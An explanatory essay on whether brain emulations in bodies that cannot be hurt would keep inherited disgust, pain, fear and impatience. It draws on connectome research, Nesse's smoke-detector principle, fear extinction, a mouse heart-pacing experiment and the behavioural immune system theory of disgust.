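# Disgust, pain, fear and impatience in brain emulations that cannot be hurt

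## What is a brain emulation, and what could still harm one?

A brain emulation is a software model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. An emulation of a human brain would have that person's memories and habits, and presumably their motivations too. Researchers widely explain four of these motivations as responses to the risk of infection, injury and early death. Disgust keeps people away from things that could infect them, such as rotting meat or an open sore. Pain makes them protect a part of the body that is damaged or about to be. Fear prepares them to escape or avoid a threat. Impatience leads them to take a small reward now over a larger one later, which makes sense for an animal that may die before the larger one arrives. Economists measure impatience as a discount rate, the rate at which a reward's present value falls with delay.

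An emulation has no flesh to infect or burn, and its software need not wear out. Would disgust, pain, fear and impatience persist in it? If not, what would happen to the moral judgments and preferences that depend on them? Nobody has emulated a human brain, so we can't test this directly. We can only infer an answer from patients, experiments and models of far smaller brains, and it depends on details of how an emulation would work.

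### Scan, model, body

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson compares brain emulation to moving old software to a new computer. One way is to study the program, guess how it works and write a replacement. Another is to write an emulator that makes the new machine look like the old one, so the program can run without anyone understanding it. Brain emulation takes the second approach. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes what this would involve, which comes down to three steps.

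Researchers first scan the brain. While the animal is alive, they record its neurons' activity with electrodes or with microscopes that detect fluorescent signs of it. After the animal dies, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image the sections with an electron microscope. They then trace each neuron from section to section, along with each synapse, where one neuron signals to another. Software does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes. The procedure destroys the brain but produces a connectome, a complete wiring diagram of it.

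Next, modellers build the model, deciding how much biological detail to give each neuron. A simple model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold, while a more elaborate one uses equations to track the ion channels in its membrane. The modellers then tune the parameters until the model's activity matches the recordings.

Finally, researchers run the model with a virtual body, which sends it sensory signals and carries out its movements. When the model moves a limb, the sensory signals change, and this affects its next movement. The virtual body also lets researchers test the model by comparing its behaviour with that of the original animal.

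Zanichelli and colleagues separate emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A simulated person might also pull a hand off a virtual stove because people in the training data do so, and we would learn nothing about pain from it. Only an emulation would pull the hand away for the original person's reasons.

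### How far the work has got

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals, chiefly the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and the fruit fly. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons. Researchers have reconstructed a piece of about the same size from the human brain, which has 86 billion neurons, but proofreaders have fully checked only 104 of the piece's roughly 16,000 cells. Recording neural activity lags behind mapping, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons simultaneously while distinguishing individual cells. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm.

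The shorter companion summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), identifies experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. It says emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. A human project, in about a decade or more, would need a coalition on the scale of CERN.

Current models mostly leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling by which substances such as dopamine change how whole circuits respond. For disgust and fear, this omission may matter more than a model's size. Biologists know of hundreds of such signals but have sensors for only a small fraction of them. No one yet knows whether a faithful emulation would also need to include hormones or the non-neuronal cells called glia. If slow chemical signals account for much of what people mean by a mood, a model without them could reproduce a flinch and still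 lack the hours of wariness that follow it.

The best-known attempt to combine all the parts is a virtual fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, published on 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg announced that the start-up Eon Systems had uploaded a fly with "91% behavior accuracy". Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), followed two days later and is much more modest. The team connected a published model of the fly brain, with about 140,000 simple neurons and 50 million connections, to a published model of the fly's body, with 87 joints, inside a physics engine. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, calculates the brain's response and moves the body. The fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to brush virtual dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats.

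The brain model steers the body and sets its speed, but separate controllers, which Eon trained to imitate real flies, do the walking. A fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body, and Eon used only a handful of them. Staff chose by hand how strongly a given neuron should turn the fly. Internal state, learning and hormonal change are largely missing, so hunger and fullness don't change this fly's response to sugar as they do a living fly's. The virtual fly could eat and clean itself, but it could not flee. A looming shadow does excite escape neurons when the brain model runs without a body, but the team had not yet built escape into the embodied version. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had not released the code linking brain to body, the one new part of the work, and that it planned a mouse brain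 of 70 million neurons within two years.

Better maps have come since. In June 2026 *Nature* published one that follows the fly's wiring beyond the brain to where it meets the rest of the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* reports that earlier maps had omitted this. A newly released connectome of a male fly also includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to the spinal cord. By September 2026 enthusiasts were posting videos of that fly "brain" playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Patrick Mineault (2026) concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". He found that most of the demonstrations whose source he could trace did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained on a single track and hardly used its eyes. He also points out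 that even a perfect wiring diagram lacks the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron.

A simulated body can move convincingly even when the brain wiring connected to it isn't responsible for the movement. In *The digital sphinx* (August 2026), John Tuthill and three co-authors connected the wiring diagram of a worm, which has no legs, to the virtual body of a fly. They then trained an artificial neural network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The virtual fly walked like a real one, but the translating network had learned how to walk, and the worm's wiring contributed nothing characteristic of either animal. By the same reasoning, an emulated person who snatched a hand from a stove would not prove that their pain circuits worked. To show that, one would have to trace the movement back to those circuits.

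### What a scan copies

Biologists distinguish a trait's function, the effect for which natural selection favoured it, from its mechanism, the circuits and signals that produce it now. For example, the function of pulling a hand away from heat is to protect tissue. Its mechanism carries signals from heat-sensitive nerve endings in the skin through the spinal cord to the arm muscles, and the brain becomes involved a moment later.

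A faithful emulation should start out with disgust, pain, fear and impatience, whether or not there is still anything to be disgusted by or afraid of. It runs the same internal causes as the original brain, and these include the brain's part of the mechanisms behind those motivations. The evolutionary function of the mechanisms doesn't affect whether the emulation has them, because that function is a fact about which ancestors left descendants and can't be found by examining brain tissue.

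The argument has two weaknesses. First, part of the mechanism behind each motivation lies outside the skull, in the skin, gut, glands and immune system, and a brain scan does not capture it. Second, the argument covers only the start of an emulation's life, and a brain that learns may change once disgust, pain, fear and impatience are no longer followed by any harm. How much of a motivation an emulation would have, and for how long, therefore depends on how its designers handle the virtual body and the brain model.

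### A hot stove in four set-ups

Suppose an emulated woman lays her virtual hand on a virtual stove that is switched on.

A **faithful body** is a virtual body that sends the same danger signals as a biological one. Simulated nerve endings in the palm begin to fire. This is nociception, the nervous system's detection of actual or threatened tissue damage, which is distinct from the experience of pain. Her hand jerks back, her heart pounds, a blister forms and the palm throbs for days. An operator could restore the hand instantly by resetting a file, but none of the signals reaching the brain model indicate this.

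With a **harmless body**, her brain model is unaltered, but her virtual body cannot be infected or injured. Her palm does not blister and will not be sore tomorrow. A designer still has to decide whether the skin should signal scalding heat that does no damage. If it signals only warmth, she would probably still flinch the first time, because she sees the glowing ring and the model contains what she learned about stoves as a child. By the hundredth time, she might not.

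In the set-up with **missing body signals**, the brain model lacks much of the input a body normally supplies. She sees her hand lying on the ring but feels neither. She may also lack interoception, the brain's sensing of the body's internal state, such as heartbeat, breathing and nausea. If the sight alarms her, her brain model may send the command for a faster pulse, but she feels no pounding in her chest.

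In an **edited brain**, someone has changed the motivational circuits themselves. The virtual nerves may carry the full signal from a burn, and the emulated person may be able to say exactly where it is and how hot, without finding it unpleasant or urgent. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests something similar for emulated laboratory animals. He proposes treating them as though they could suffer, which might mean giving them virtual painkillers or leaving the pain systems out of the model.

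Designers could combine these set-ups, but the explanations are worth keeping separate. If the woman leaves her hand on the stove, it may be because her skin did not burn, the signal of a burn never arrived, or the signal arrived but had no effect. Evidence about one case does not carry over to the others. For example, a patient who has lost sensation in a limb resembles the woman with missing body signals, but is a poor guide to her life in a harmless body, where all her senses work and never signal an injury.

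Whether an emulation would feel anything at all is also disputed. The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reports Eric Mandelbaum's objection that if consciousness depends on the particular electrical and chemical workings of neurons, a copy made at the level of whole neurons might not be conscious. We can study what an emulation would do and choose without settling this, though using the word "pain" always raises the question again.

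### Invulnerable in which respect?

A living body keeps its brain alive, by supplying oxygen and nutrients and protecting it with a skull, and connects it to the world. Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, argue that emulation would divide these two jobs between different things. Computer hardware, which they call the substrate, would keep the mind running in a room that the person never perceives. The body that the person experiences would be a robot or a figure in a virtual world, and software would route the signals between it and the brain model.

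They do not think an emulation could do without the second kind of body. Maps of the body and the senses extend through much of the brain, including frontal areas that handle planning. From this they conclude that abstract thought could not work in isolation from these maps. The anatomy supports the need for some body but does not establish how much of a body an emulation needs, and they suppose that an emulation could switch bodies on demand.

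They also cite a demonstration in which a volunteer sees through a remote robot's camera and steers its gaze. When someone threatens the robot, for example by holding it over a cliff, the volunteer's skin response is equivalent to their response to a threat against their own body. So a person can feel alarm for a body whose destruction would not harm them. But the volunteer has a biological body that can sweat and has used the robot only briefly, so the case supports only a prediction about an emulation's early reactions.

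A brain emulation is nearly invulnerable to damage to the body it experiences as its own. If a crash destroys its robot body, the emulated person keeps running elsewhere. The hardware that runs the emulation is also replaceable, and a well-designed system would move the emulation to a spare machine with little or no interruption. According to Linssen and Lemmens, the person dies only when the model stops irreversibly, for instance because its data is lost. Engineers could make that very unlikely, but not impossible.

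People with access to the machine are a more ordinary danger. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) considers emulations extremely vulnerable by default. He writes that their data and mental states "can be erased or changed by anybody with access to the system" (quoted in Chomanski). An intruder could also copy an emulation without its noticing. Alteration is the strangest of these threats for a mind that relies on its motivations for protection, because someone who can edit the brain model can also change its fear of being edited.

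Chomanski uses a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another when they lack something they need to flourish, can get it only from that other person, and that person is free to withhold it. Vulnerability falls as the number of independent suppliers rises. An emulation needs computing time every second. If a single company provides it, the emulation is as dependent as a small child, but has an adult's mind and no prospect of outgrowing its dependence. Chomanski compares this to a device hidden in somebody's body that lets a stranger change their personality or kill them at the press of a button. Creating a person in that condition might be acceptable if the stranger were certain to be just, but it would be monstrous if strangers were cruel. Because real people fall in between, he relies on institutions for protection, preferably several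 competing ones, more than on anyone's good character.

Backups can make death less harmful to an emulation. Sandberg told Live Science that emulations can have "partial deaths that do not seem as bad", in which a person dies and is restored from a stored copy without the memories made since. How much the person loses depends on the age of the backup. Someone who stores a copy every night loses at most a day, but might lose ten years if a disaster also destroys the recent copies. This holds only if the restored copy counts as the same person, a condition that Sandberg states himself. Backups also don't prevent theft, since each one is another copy that could be stolen, and if an alteration goes unnoticed for long enough, the backups will contain it too.

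### What disgust, pain and fear would miss

The table pairs the old dangers with their closest digital counterparts, though the matches are loose. The last column is an inference from the limits of what an emulation can sense.

| Biological danger | Nearest digital counterpart | What it could do | Would an inherited drive respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | Malware | Alter or copy the model, or take over the machine that runs it | Disgust would not. Malware has no smell, taste or visible sores unless a designer supplies them. |
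| Injury | Corrupted data, failing hardware | Damage memories, skills or the virtual body's signals | Pain might, if the fault happened to disturb the virtual nerves. A lost memory would not hurt. |
| Ageing | Loss of funding | Force the emulation to run more slowly, or put it in storage | Hardly. Slow running feels normal from within; the person would notice only that the outside world had sped up. |
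| Death | Deletion of the model and all its backups | End the person for good | Fear might, given a warning. Deletion itself causes no sensation. |

The entry for ageing needs a qualification, because an emulation could also age mentally. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, notes that faster emulations would age faster mentally, and that emulations short of money could be run very slowly or stored periodically instead of dying. Linssen and Lemmens add that human brains may be unsuited to living for thousands of years, since old memories might decay or interfere with one another. None of the four motivations evolved to detect such memory problems either.

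Disgust and pain depend almost entirely on the senses. An emulation's senses belong to its virtual body, while malware and deletion act on the hardware and data behind it. The woman at the stove might recoil from a ring that cannot burn her, yet feel nothing while somebody corrupts her memories of last year. Fear is different because people can fear what they have only read about. News of an approaching virus or an unpaid bill could frighten an emulation, as a diagnosis frightens a patient. Linssen and Lemmens expect war or economic crisis to do the same, which is one reason they doubt that death anxiety would disappear.

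A designer could make some real threats trigger disgust or pain without changing the brain model, for example by making infected files smell of rot or a failing disk feel like a toothache. These signals would protect the person only if the person could do something about the threat. The reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot stove, for instance, would not move a file to a safer server.

### Hanson's copied workers

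Hanson gives the fullest picture of a society of emulations, or "ems" as he calls them. He outlined it in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. In his scenario, once scanning works, employers copy the best few hundred human workers in enormous numbers. Competition among the copies drives wages down until they barely cover the cost of running an em. Most ems think about a thousand times faster than a human, and many are short-lived copies that end or retire within hours. The rest work for perhaps a subjective century, then retire to slower, cheaper speeds. The whole era might last only a year or two in ordinary time.

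Hanson does not regard this as misery. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in his Econlib review, Hanson writes that poor ems "need not suffer physical hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness", hard labour or sudden unexpected death. His workers have something close to the harmless body described above, since they live mostly in virtual reality, where nothing has to hurt them.

Caplan replies that even if ems need not suffer pain or sudden death, their owners could still threaten them with both. Hanson argues that employers in advanced economies hardly ever use pain as a punishment, which suggests that it does not motivate skilled workers well. Caplan answers that free workers would quit if they were treated this way, and that where workers could not quit, as in the labour systems of Stalin and the Nazis, the authorities used pain freely. Even Stalin's nuclear scientists, who succeeded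 in building a bomb, worked in fear of execution.

Caplan's argument is stronger. Pain is rare in modern offices, but office workers can leave, and an em whose employer also owns its hardware cannot. Hanson's description could still prove accurate if owners found kindness cheaper or the law required it. But the em's safety would then depend on a decision about its virtual body that its owner could reverse at any time. If that happened, the pain circuits copied from the original worker would make the threat of pain effective.

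## Does a drive fade when its danger disappears?

An emulation's fear, disgust and pain should at first outlast the dangers they protect against, just as a smoke alarm still goes off in a fireproof building because fireproofing the walls does not change its sensor. How long these drives last depends on what the brain learns and what signals it receives from its body.

### Why so many alarms are false

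The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains why healthy defences so often go off needlessly. Suppose an animal hears a noise that a lion might have made. Fleeing costs energy whether or not the lion is there. Staying costs nothing if there is no lion, and a great deal if there is one. If p is the chance that a lion made the noise, staying costs on average p multiplied by the cost of being caught. Assuming that flight gives complete protection, the animal does best to flee whenever

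p > (cost of fleeing) / (cost of being caught)

In Nesse's example, an animal loses 100 calories by fleeing and 10,000 by being caught. It should therefore run from a noise if the chance that a lion made it exceeds 1 in 100, even if the noise is very probably harmless.

Nesse concludes that 99% of such flights will be false alarms. Strictly, this holds only for noises right at the threshold, since louder ones are more likely to be lions. His earlier and fuller analysis, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, shows how much the proportion can vary. In one example, being caught is 1,000 times as harmful as fleeing, and predators usually make louder noises than harmless animals do. Half of all flights are false alarms if predators make half of the noises, rising to 89% if they make a tenth. In both cases the animal almost always flees from a real predator.

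The calories stand in for survival and reproduction, which are much harder to measure. Nesse could find no data on how much real signs of danger overlap with harmless ones. The principle therefore explains why false alarms should be common, but we can't use it to work out how many a particular person should have.

Suppose being caught does less harm. If the harm is equivalent to losing 1,000 calories, the animal should flee only when the chance of a lion exceeds 10%. If it is equivalent to losing 200, the chance must exceed 50%. Below 100 calories, the animal should not run even from a lion in plain view, so if being caught does no harm, it should never flee. An emulation's virtual body would burn no calories by running, but a false alarm would still take up time and attention, so the same conclusion holds.

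Animals do not make this calculation. Those whose nervous systems happened to respond at about the right level left more descendants in a world where lions could kill them. An emulation would inherit a threshold suited to that world.

The inherited threshold can move, however. Bateson, Brilot and Nettle (2011), in *Anxiety*, express the best threshold as the product of two ratios:

threshold = (chance of no threat / chance of a threat) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed threat)

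An animal should respond to weaker evidence of a threat when threats are common, and also when it is in a poor state to cope with one. Bateson and her colleagues cite evidence for both. Animals in exposed places tend to interpret ambiguous signs as threatening, and pregnant and nursing females are more watchful. Some reef fish have a weaker stress response if they have had access to cleaner wrasse, small fish that eat their parasites, presumably because they are healthier and could cope better with an attack.

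A scan would therefore copy a threshold along with the brain's ways of adjusting it. These adjustments depend on cues such as a wound, open ground or a recent attack, and our ancestors never needed a cue for being impossible to hurt. If an emulated man's virtual body limped across a bare hillside, he would probably become easier to alarm, even if nothing there could hurt him. A body that always felt fit and rested might make him harder to alarm.

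Telling him that he was safe might not help much. In *Anxiety Disorders in Evolutionary Perspective*, Nesse writes that logical explanations of why a snake or spider is harmless do nothing to reduce anxiety about it. He attributes this to the brain having evolved a fast pathway for danger signals first, and later a slower one that takes account of context and experience but isn't fully integrated with the first. Most of Nesse's patients with snake phobias had never met a snake in the wild, and he could not recall one who had been bitten. While writing the chapter, he felt slightly uneasy about a webcam on a curved, snake-like stand until he bent it upright.

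Nesse's patients are in a situation much like that of an emulation in a body that cannot be hurt. The danger they fear is practically absent where they live, and many of them know this, but their fear has lasted for years. Phobias are extreme cases, though, and reassurance may work better on milder fears.

### Learning that something is safe

Experience can weaken a drive even when explanation doesn't. If a cue that once came before harm keeps appearing without it, the response to the cue weakens. Psychologists call this extinction, and Nesse treats it as an adjustment of the threshold to new evidence. Therapists treat phobias this way, by having patients stay near the thing they fear. Nesse reports that brief exposures don't work, but that exposures lasting from many minutes to hours reliably cure simple phobias.

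Fear can fade even when some danger remains. In one experiment that Nesse cites, experienced dogs stayed calm when a signal warned of a shock, because they could easily escape it. An emulated person who could switch off a burn at will might also stop fearing burns, even if each one still hurt for a moment.

Extinction usually suppresses a fear without erasing it. Pavlov found that a response he had extinguished in his dogs could reappear after a rest. Fear can also return when an animal meets the cue outside the place where it learned the cue was safe, or after an unexpected shock. The usual explanation is that the old association survives alongside a newer one that depends more on time and place.

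Decades of harmless living might therefore leave an emulation's old fear largely intact. Even after the woman at the harmless stove had stopped flinching, she might flinch again if she moved to a different virtual world or if a software fault sent one burst of pain through her palm. If an operator restored her from a backup made before her first visit to the stove, she would have to learn again that it was safe.

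She also has to touch the stove to learn anything about it. Panic disorder shows how fear can grow without any danger when someone avoids that test. A panic attack is usually a false alarm, but according to Nesse, people react to it as though they had met a real predator. Their threshold drops, which makes another attack more likely, and many begin to stay at home. In modern life they can do so for weeks. When they finally go out, even a slight cue can set off another attack.

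Virtual reality would make avoidance even easier. An emulated man who was afraid of dogs could live in a city without any, and his fear might never fade. Nesse suggests that drugs that block panic may help raise the threshold for panic again, by preventing the attacks that keep lowering it. A designer might get the same effect by reducing an emulation's fear while it explored, then restoring the original settings.

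Extinction weakens learned responses to cues that predict harm, but a burn signal from the skin hurts without any learning. Repetition can also dull some unlearned responses, including the withdrawal reflex of a sea slug, but there is no reason to expect a person to unlearn pain as they might unlearn a fear of stoves.

### Loss over generations

Some animals have lost their fear. In *Fear and Fitness* (1994), Marks and Nesse note that many species on long-isolated islands without predators lost the tendency to flee, fight or hide. When people arrived and brought predators, the tame animals often died out quickly. The dodo is a well-known example.

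Marks and Nesse mention this loss of fear only briefly and give no measurements, but it is easy to explain. Where there are no predators, an animal that keeps stopping to look for them loses time for feeding and mating and gains nothing, so bolder animals leave more offspring. Mutations that weaken fear can also spread by chance, since no predator kills the animals that carry them.

Some differences between populations arise in other ways. Bateson and colleagues write that Belding's ground squirrels have stronger anxiety-like responses in populations that face more predators. Stress hormones already differ between these populations within a few weeks of the pups leaving the nest. Even so, the difference may not be inherited, because stress early in life, even in the womb, can make an animal easier to alarm later. The squirrels are better evidence that fear varies with danger than that natural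 selection removes it.

Natural selection requires births, deaths and inherited differences, and a single emulation has none of these. No individual dodo became tame because its species had been safe for a long time. Nesse guesses that people might evolve a suitable fear of guns and electrical wires in another 10,000 years or so. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience 10,000 years in a decade, but no generations would pass, so natural selection would not alter its fears. People could select for boldness by making many copies and keeping only the boldest, but their choice, rather than the safety of the virtual world, would cause the change.

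The way a fear develops might change within one generation. In experiments by Susan Mineka and colleagues, which Nesse describes, infant monkeys raised in a laboratory happily reached across a toy snake for a piece of banana. After watching one video of another monkey reacting to a snake with fear, they developed a lasting fear of snakes. A similar video of a monkey frightened by a flower did not have a comparable effect. The monkeys had apparently inherited a readiness to learn to fear snakes.

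An adult whose brain is scanned has already had such lessons, and the scan copies their effects. Linssen and Lemmens also imagine software that grows a whole human brain from a single simulated cell. A child who grew up this way, among people who never showed fear of snakes, might never become afraid of them. But that would tell us little about a scanned adult, who would have to lose a fear already acquired.

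### A faster heart and a more cautious mouse

More than a century ago, William James and others proposed that emotion depends on bodily sensations, such as the feeling of a pounding heart, so that the body's response helps produce fear as well as following from it. If so, removing the signals from the body could weaken fear without any learning. The idea is hard to test because drugs and pacemakers that speed up the heart tend to have other effects.

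In *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state* (2023), Hsueh, Chen and colleagues used a more precise method. They injected mice with a virus carrying the gene for a light-sensitive protein, which only the heart muscle cells produced. The mice wore small vests fitted with a light, and each flash passed through the skin and triggered a heartbeat. This let the researchers pace the heart at 900 beats a minute, in half-second bursts, while the mice moved freely.

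The racing heart did not seem unpleasant in itself. When the light worked on only one side of a chamber, the mice spent as much time on that side as on the other. It also did not change how they responded to a hot plate. But on a raised maze with walled and open arms, mice with racing hearts spent less time in the open arms than control mice did. They also avoided the middle of an open arena. Pacing the heart at 660 beats a minute, within the normal range, had no such effect.

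In another test, thirsty mice pressed a lever for water. When there was no risk of a shock, mice with racing hearts pressed as often as control mice. When 10% of presses brought a mild shock, the mice with racing hearts pressed less, and three of the eight did not finish the session. The control mice cut back only when the researchers raised the share of presses that brought a shock to 30%.

A racing heart therefore made mice more cautious when they already had a reason to be. In terms of the smoke-detector principle, it seems to have lowered their threshold for responding to a threat. The effect also depended on the posterior insula, a brain region that processes signals from inside the body. The faster heartbeat increased activity there, and when the researchers inhibited the region, the mice became less anxious.

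The result is weaker evidence about an emulation that receives no signal from a heart. Hsueh and colleagues made the mice's hearts beat faster, but their method could not slow them below their normal rate. The finding that a fast heartbeat raises fear does not prove that fear needs a heartbeat. A mouse that felt nothing from its heart might still keep to the walled arms because it could see the drop.

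People with spinal cord injuries come closer to the missing-signals case, since an injury high in the neck cuts off feeling from most of the body. So do people with autonomic failure, whose nerves no longer regulate heart rate and blood pressure properly, so a fright may not make their hearts race. Some of these patients describe their emotions as duller than before, while others report little change. Neither condition removes every signal. The vagus nerve connects the heart and gut to the brain without passing through the spinal cord, and people with autonomic failure can still feel much of their bodies. Emotion can therefore survive the loss of much bodily feedback, but we can't tell from these patients what would happen if all of it stopped.

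### Could software replace a heartbeat?

Young, Ericson and Schooler (2026), in *I sync, therefore I am*, argue that a brain needs its body's rhythms. They describe how the heart, lungs and stomach continually influence brain activity. For example, people rate emotional stimuli as more intense when the stimuli appear while the heart is contracting, but the brain responds more weakly to painful and neutral stimuli at that moment. They accept that a brain in a vat might be conscious, but argue that its experience would differ in kind from that of a brain in a body.

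James quoted the French physician Paul Sollier's account of a patient who knew that he had a heart but could hardly feel it beat, and who was unmoved by events that ought to have moved him. "I do not feel myself alive," the man said. An emulation without interoception might report something similar, though we can't tell from a single old case whether the missing sensations caused the man's numbness or some other illness caused both.

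Young and colleagues also discuss an operation for severe epilepsy in which surgeons disconnect one hemisphere of the brain but leave its blood supply in place. The isolated hemisphere continues to produce slow waves like those of sleep even while the patient is awake. Young and colleagues call this hemisphere a useful but imperfect model of a brain without a body. The operation also cuts it off from the other hemisphere and from deeper brain structures, any of which might normally keep it awake.

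All this evidence concerns brains whose bodily signals are absent or disturbed, so it does not show that the signals have to come from a biological body. Linssen and Lemmens argue that a scan could include the spinal cord, and even the nerves leading to the muscles and sense organs. Software would then have to imitate only the signals at the far ends of these nerves, where the neural code is simpler and better understood than in the brain. They point out that prostheses already translate between nerves and machines.

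The mouse experiment gives their reply some support. A light on a vest set the rhythm of the heart, and the animals' behaviour changed even though no threat had made the heart race. The change seems to depend on the signal that reaches the brain, whatever started it. But in the mice that signal still travelled from a living heart through living nerves. The prostheses that Linssen and Lemmens mention deal with movement, touch and limb position, and a churning stomach or the hormones that circulate after a fright may be harder to imitate.

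A virtual heart would have to respond to the brain model from moment to moment, because the brain speeds up the heart and the faster heart in turn affects the brain. A recorded heartbeat could not do this. The virtual heart would also have to match the emulation's speed. For an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human brain, a heart that beat once a second by an ordinary clock would seem to beat about once every seventeen minutes. These engineering problems are demanding, but none of the evidence so far suggests that they are impossible to solve.

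### What each set-up predicts

A drive should last if the person's simulated body is faithful. The signals that trigger the drive still arrive, and cues such as a glowing stove still come before pain, so the person has no reason to learn that they are safe. Repeated injuries might even make the drive stronger. The main exception is a threat the person can easily end, as the dogs could escape their shocks.

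In a body that cannot be hurt, the person's first reactions should be close to normal. Their fear of things they meet often should then weaken, but they could go on fearing things they avoid indefinitely. If the virtual skin never signals damage, the pain circuits have little to respond to, but they still work.

Missing body signals could weaken a drive from the first day, before the person has learned anything. The effect would probably be uneven, so someone might recognise a threat and move away from it but feel less alarmed than before. It is uncertain how much less alarmed they would feel, because the mouse experiment added a signal rather than removing one, and patients have lost only some of theirs.

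In an edited brain, whether a drive fades depends on which circuits someone has changed, and it can fade even if the brain is not safe and has learned nothing from experience. The closest human comparison is with people who have lost a drive to brain damage, such as the patient known as S.M., who shows almost no fear of outside threats.

If an emulated woman stopped fearing the stove, an observer could not tell from that alone which of these had happened. Giving her back a faithful body would help to distinguish them. If she had learned that the stove was safe, one burn should quickly revive her fear. If her fear had faded because she could not feel her heart race, it should return with the heartbeat, perhaps before she touched anything. If someone had edited her fear circuits, she might burn her hand, feel the pain, and reach for the stove again.

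## How does disgust guard against infection, and would it outlast infection?

Bacteria are too small to see, so the brain has to guess where infection is from signs such as the smell of decay or an open sore. These signs set off disgust whether or not microbes are present. A virtual world without infection could therefore still be full of disgusting things. But many psychologists think that disgust grows stronger when a person's body is vulnerable to infection. If they are right, disgust might fade in a body that can't catch anything.

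### From a bad smell to a turned stomach

In *Disgust* (2013), Tybur, Lieberman and colleagues break the process into steps. First, the senses pick up cues that usually accompany pathogens, the microbes that cause disease. Rotting changes the colour of fruit. Maggots on a carcass show that the animal has been dead long enough for microbes to multiply. The nose responds to particular chemicals in faeces, and the tongue can taste the lactic acid that builds up where there are many bacteria.

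The brain then combines the cues to estimate how likely pathogens are to be present. By the smoke-detector principle, it should act on weak evidence, because an infection usually does more harm than a wasted meal. In a later review, Tybur and Lieberman add that people often treat such cues as infectious when they are not, and learn new cues by watching what disgusts others.

Someone who avoided every risk of infection would never eat, touch anyone or have sex. In the model, the brain therefore weighs the risk against whatever the contact offers. Tybur and his co-authors describe this in words, but a simplified version is:

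value of contact = benefit of contact − (chance of infection × cost of infection)

The lower the value, the stronger the disgust. They suggest that the feeling may simply be how the result of this calculation reaches consciousness.

Some evidence supports the weighing step. *Why do people vary in disgust?* (Tybur, Çınar and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which volunteers who had fasted for 15 hours showed less disgust on their faces at unappetising food than volunteers who had eaten lunch, though only 44 people took part. In another experiment, parents found their own baby's soiled nappy less disgusting than a stranger's baby's, even when they did not know which was which. *Behavioral Immune System* (Yamada, Tanaka and Iwasa, 2021) reports a study in which sexually aroused men felt less disgust and also judged the risk of catching a sexually transmitted disease to be lower.

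Finally, the body responds. The nose wrinkles, restricting airflow, and the eyes narrow. Nausea suppresses appetite, and the person draws back. The immune system may also prepare for infection. In one experiment that Tybur and colleagues cite, people who looked at photographs of sneezing or pox-marked faces produced more interleukin-6, a protein that helps the body fight infection. Those who reported the most disgust tended to produce the least of it.

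Disgust can also outlast the event that caused it. After a bout of nausea, people tend to blame something they ate rather than the weather or their clothes. Psychologists call this the sauce béarnaise effect, after Martin Seligman, who fell ill following a steak dinner and could not stand the sauce afterwards, although he knew that a stomach virus was responsible. People also treat a clean object as contaminated once it has touched a dirty one, and an object can disgust them just by resembling something dirty. A widely used questionnaire asks how people would feel if a friend offered them chocolate shaped like dog mess, although the chocolate could not infect anybody. An emulated person who knew that infection was impossible would be in much the same position as Seligman, still disgusted by things they knew to be harmless.

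### Sexual disgust is partly a separate system

Infection does not explain all of disgust. Lieberman, Billingsley and Patrick (2018), in *Consumption, contact and copulation*, argue that disgust comes from separate mental programmes for deciding what to eat, what to touch and with whom to have sex. In the 2013 model, sexual disgust evolved from the older defence against pathogens but answers a different question: would sex with this person be a poor use of one's chances to reproduce? Its cues include signs of kinship, such as having grown up in the same home. A woman can hug her father without disgust, and feels it only if sex comes into question. (The model also includes moral disgust, which serves to coordinate condemnation of wrongdoers.)

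In an older account, Paul Rozin, Jonathan Haidt and Clark McCauley proposed that disgust grew out of distaste for poisons, and that corpses, wounds and sex disgust people by reminding them that they are animals. An emulation has no animal body, so it might need less protection from that thought, which would give it a reason to lose its disgust other than being safe from infection. Tybur and his co-authors reply that breathing and sleeping are just as animal, yet nobody finds them disgusting. Without an independent way to tell which acts remind people of their animal nature, the theory doesn't explain why some acts are disgusting and others aren't. Their own account explains disgust at corpses and wounds more simply, because both can carry disease.

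### Does disgust rise in a vulnerable body?

The psychologist Mark Schaller includes disgust in the behavioural immune system, his name for a proposed set of psychological mechanisms that detect signs of infection and prompt avoidance. Fighting an infection uses energy and can damage tissue, so avoiding one is useful, especially for people whose bodies would cope badly with it. Schaller and others therefore predict that the more vulnerable people are to infection, the more they will avoid it.

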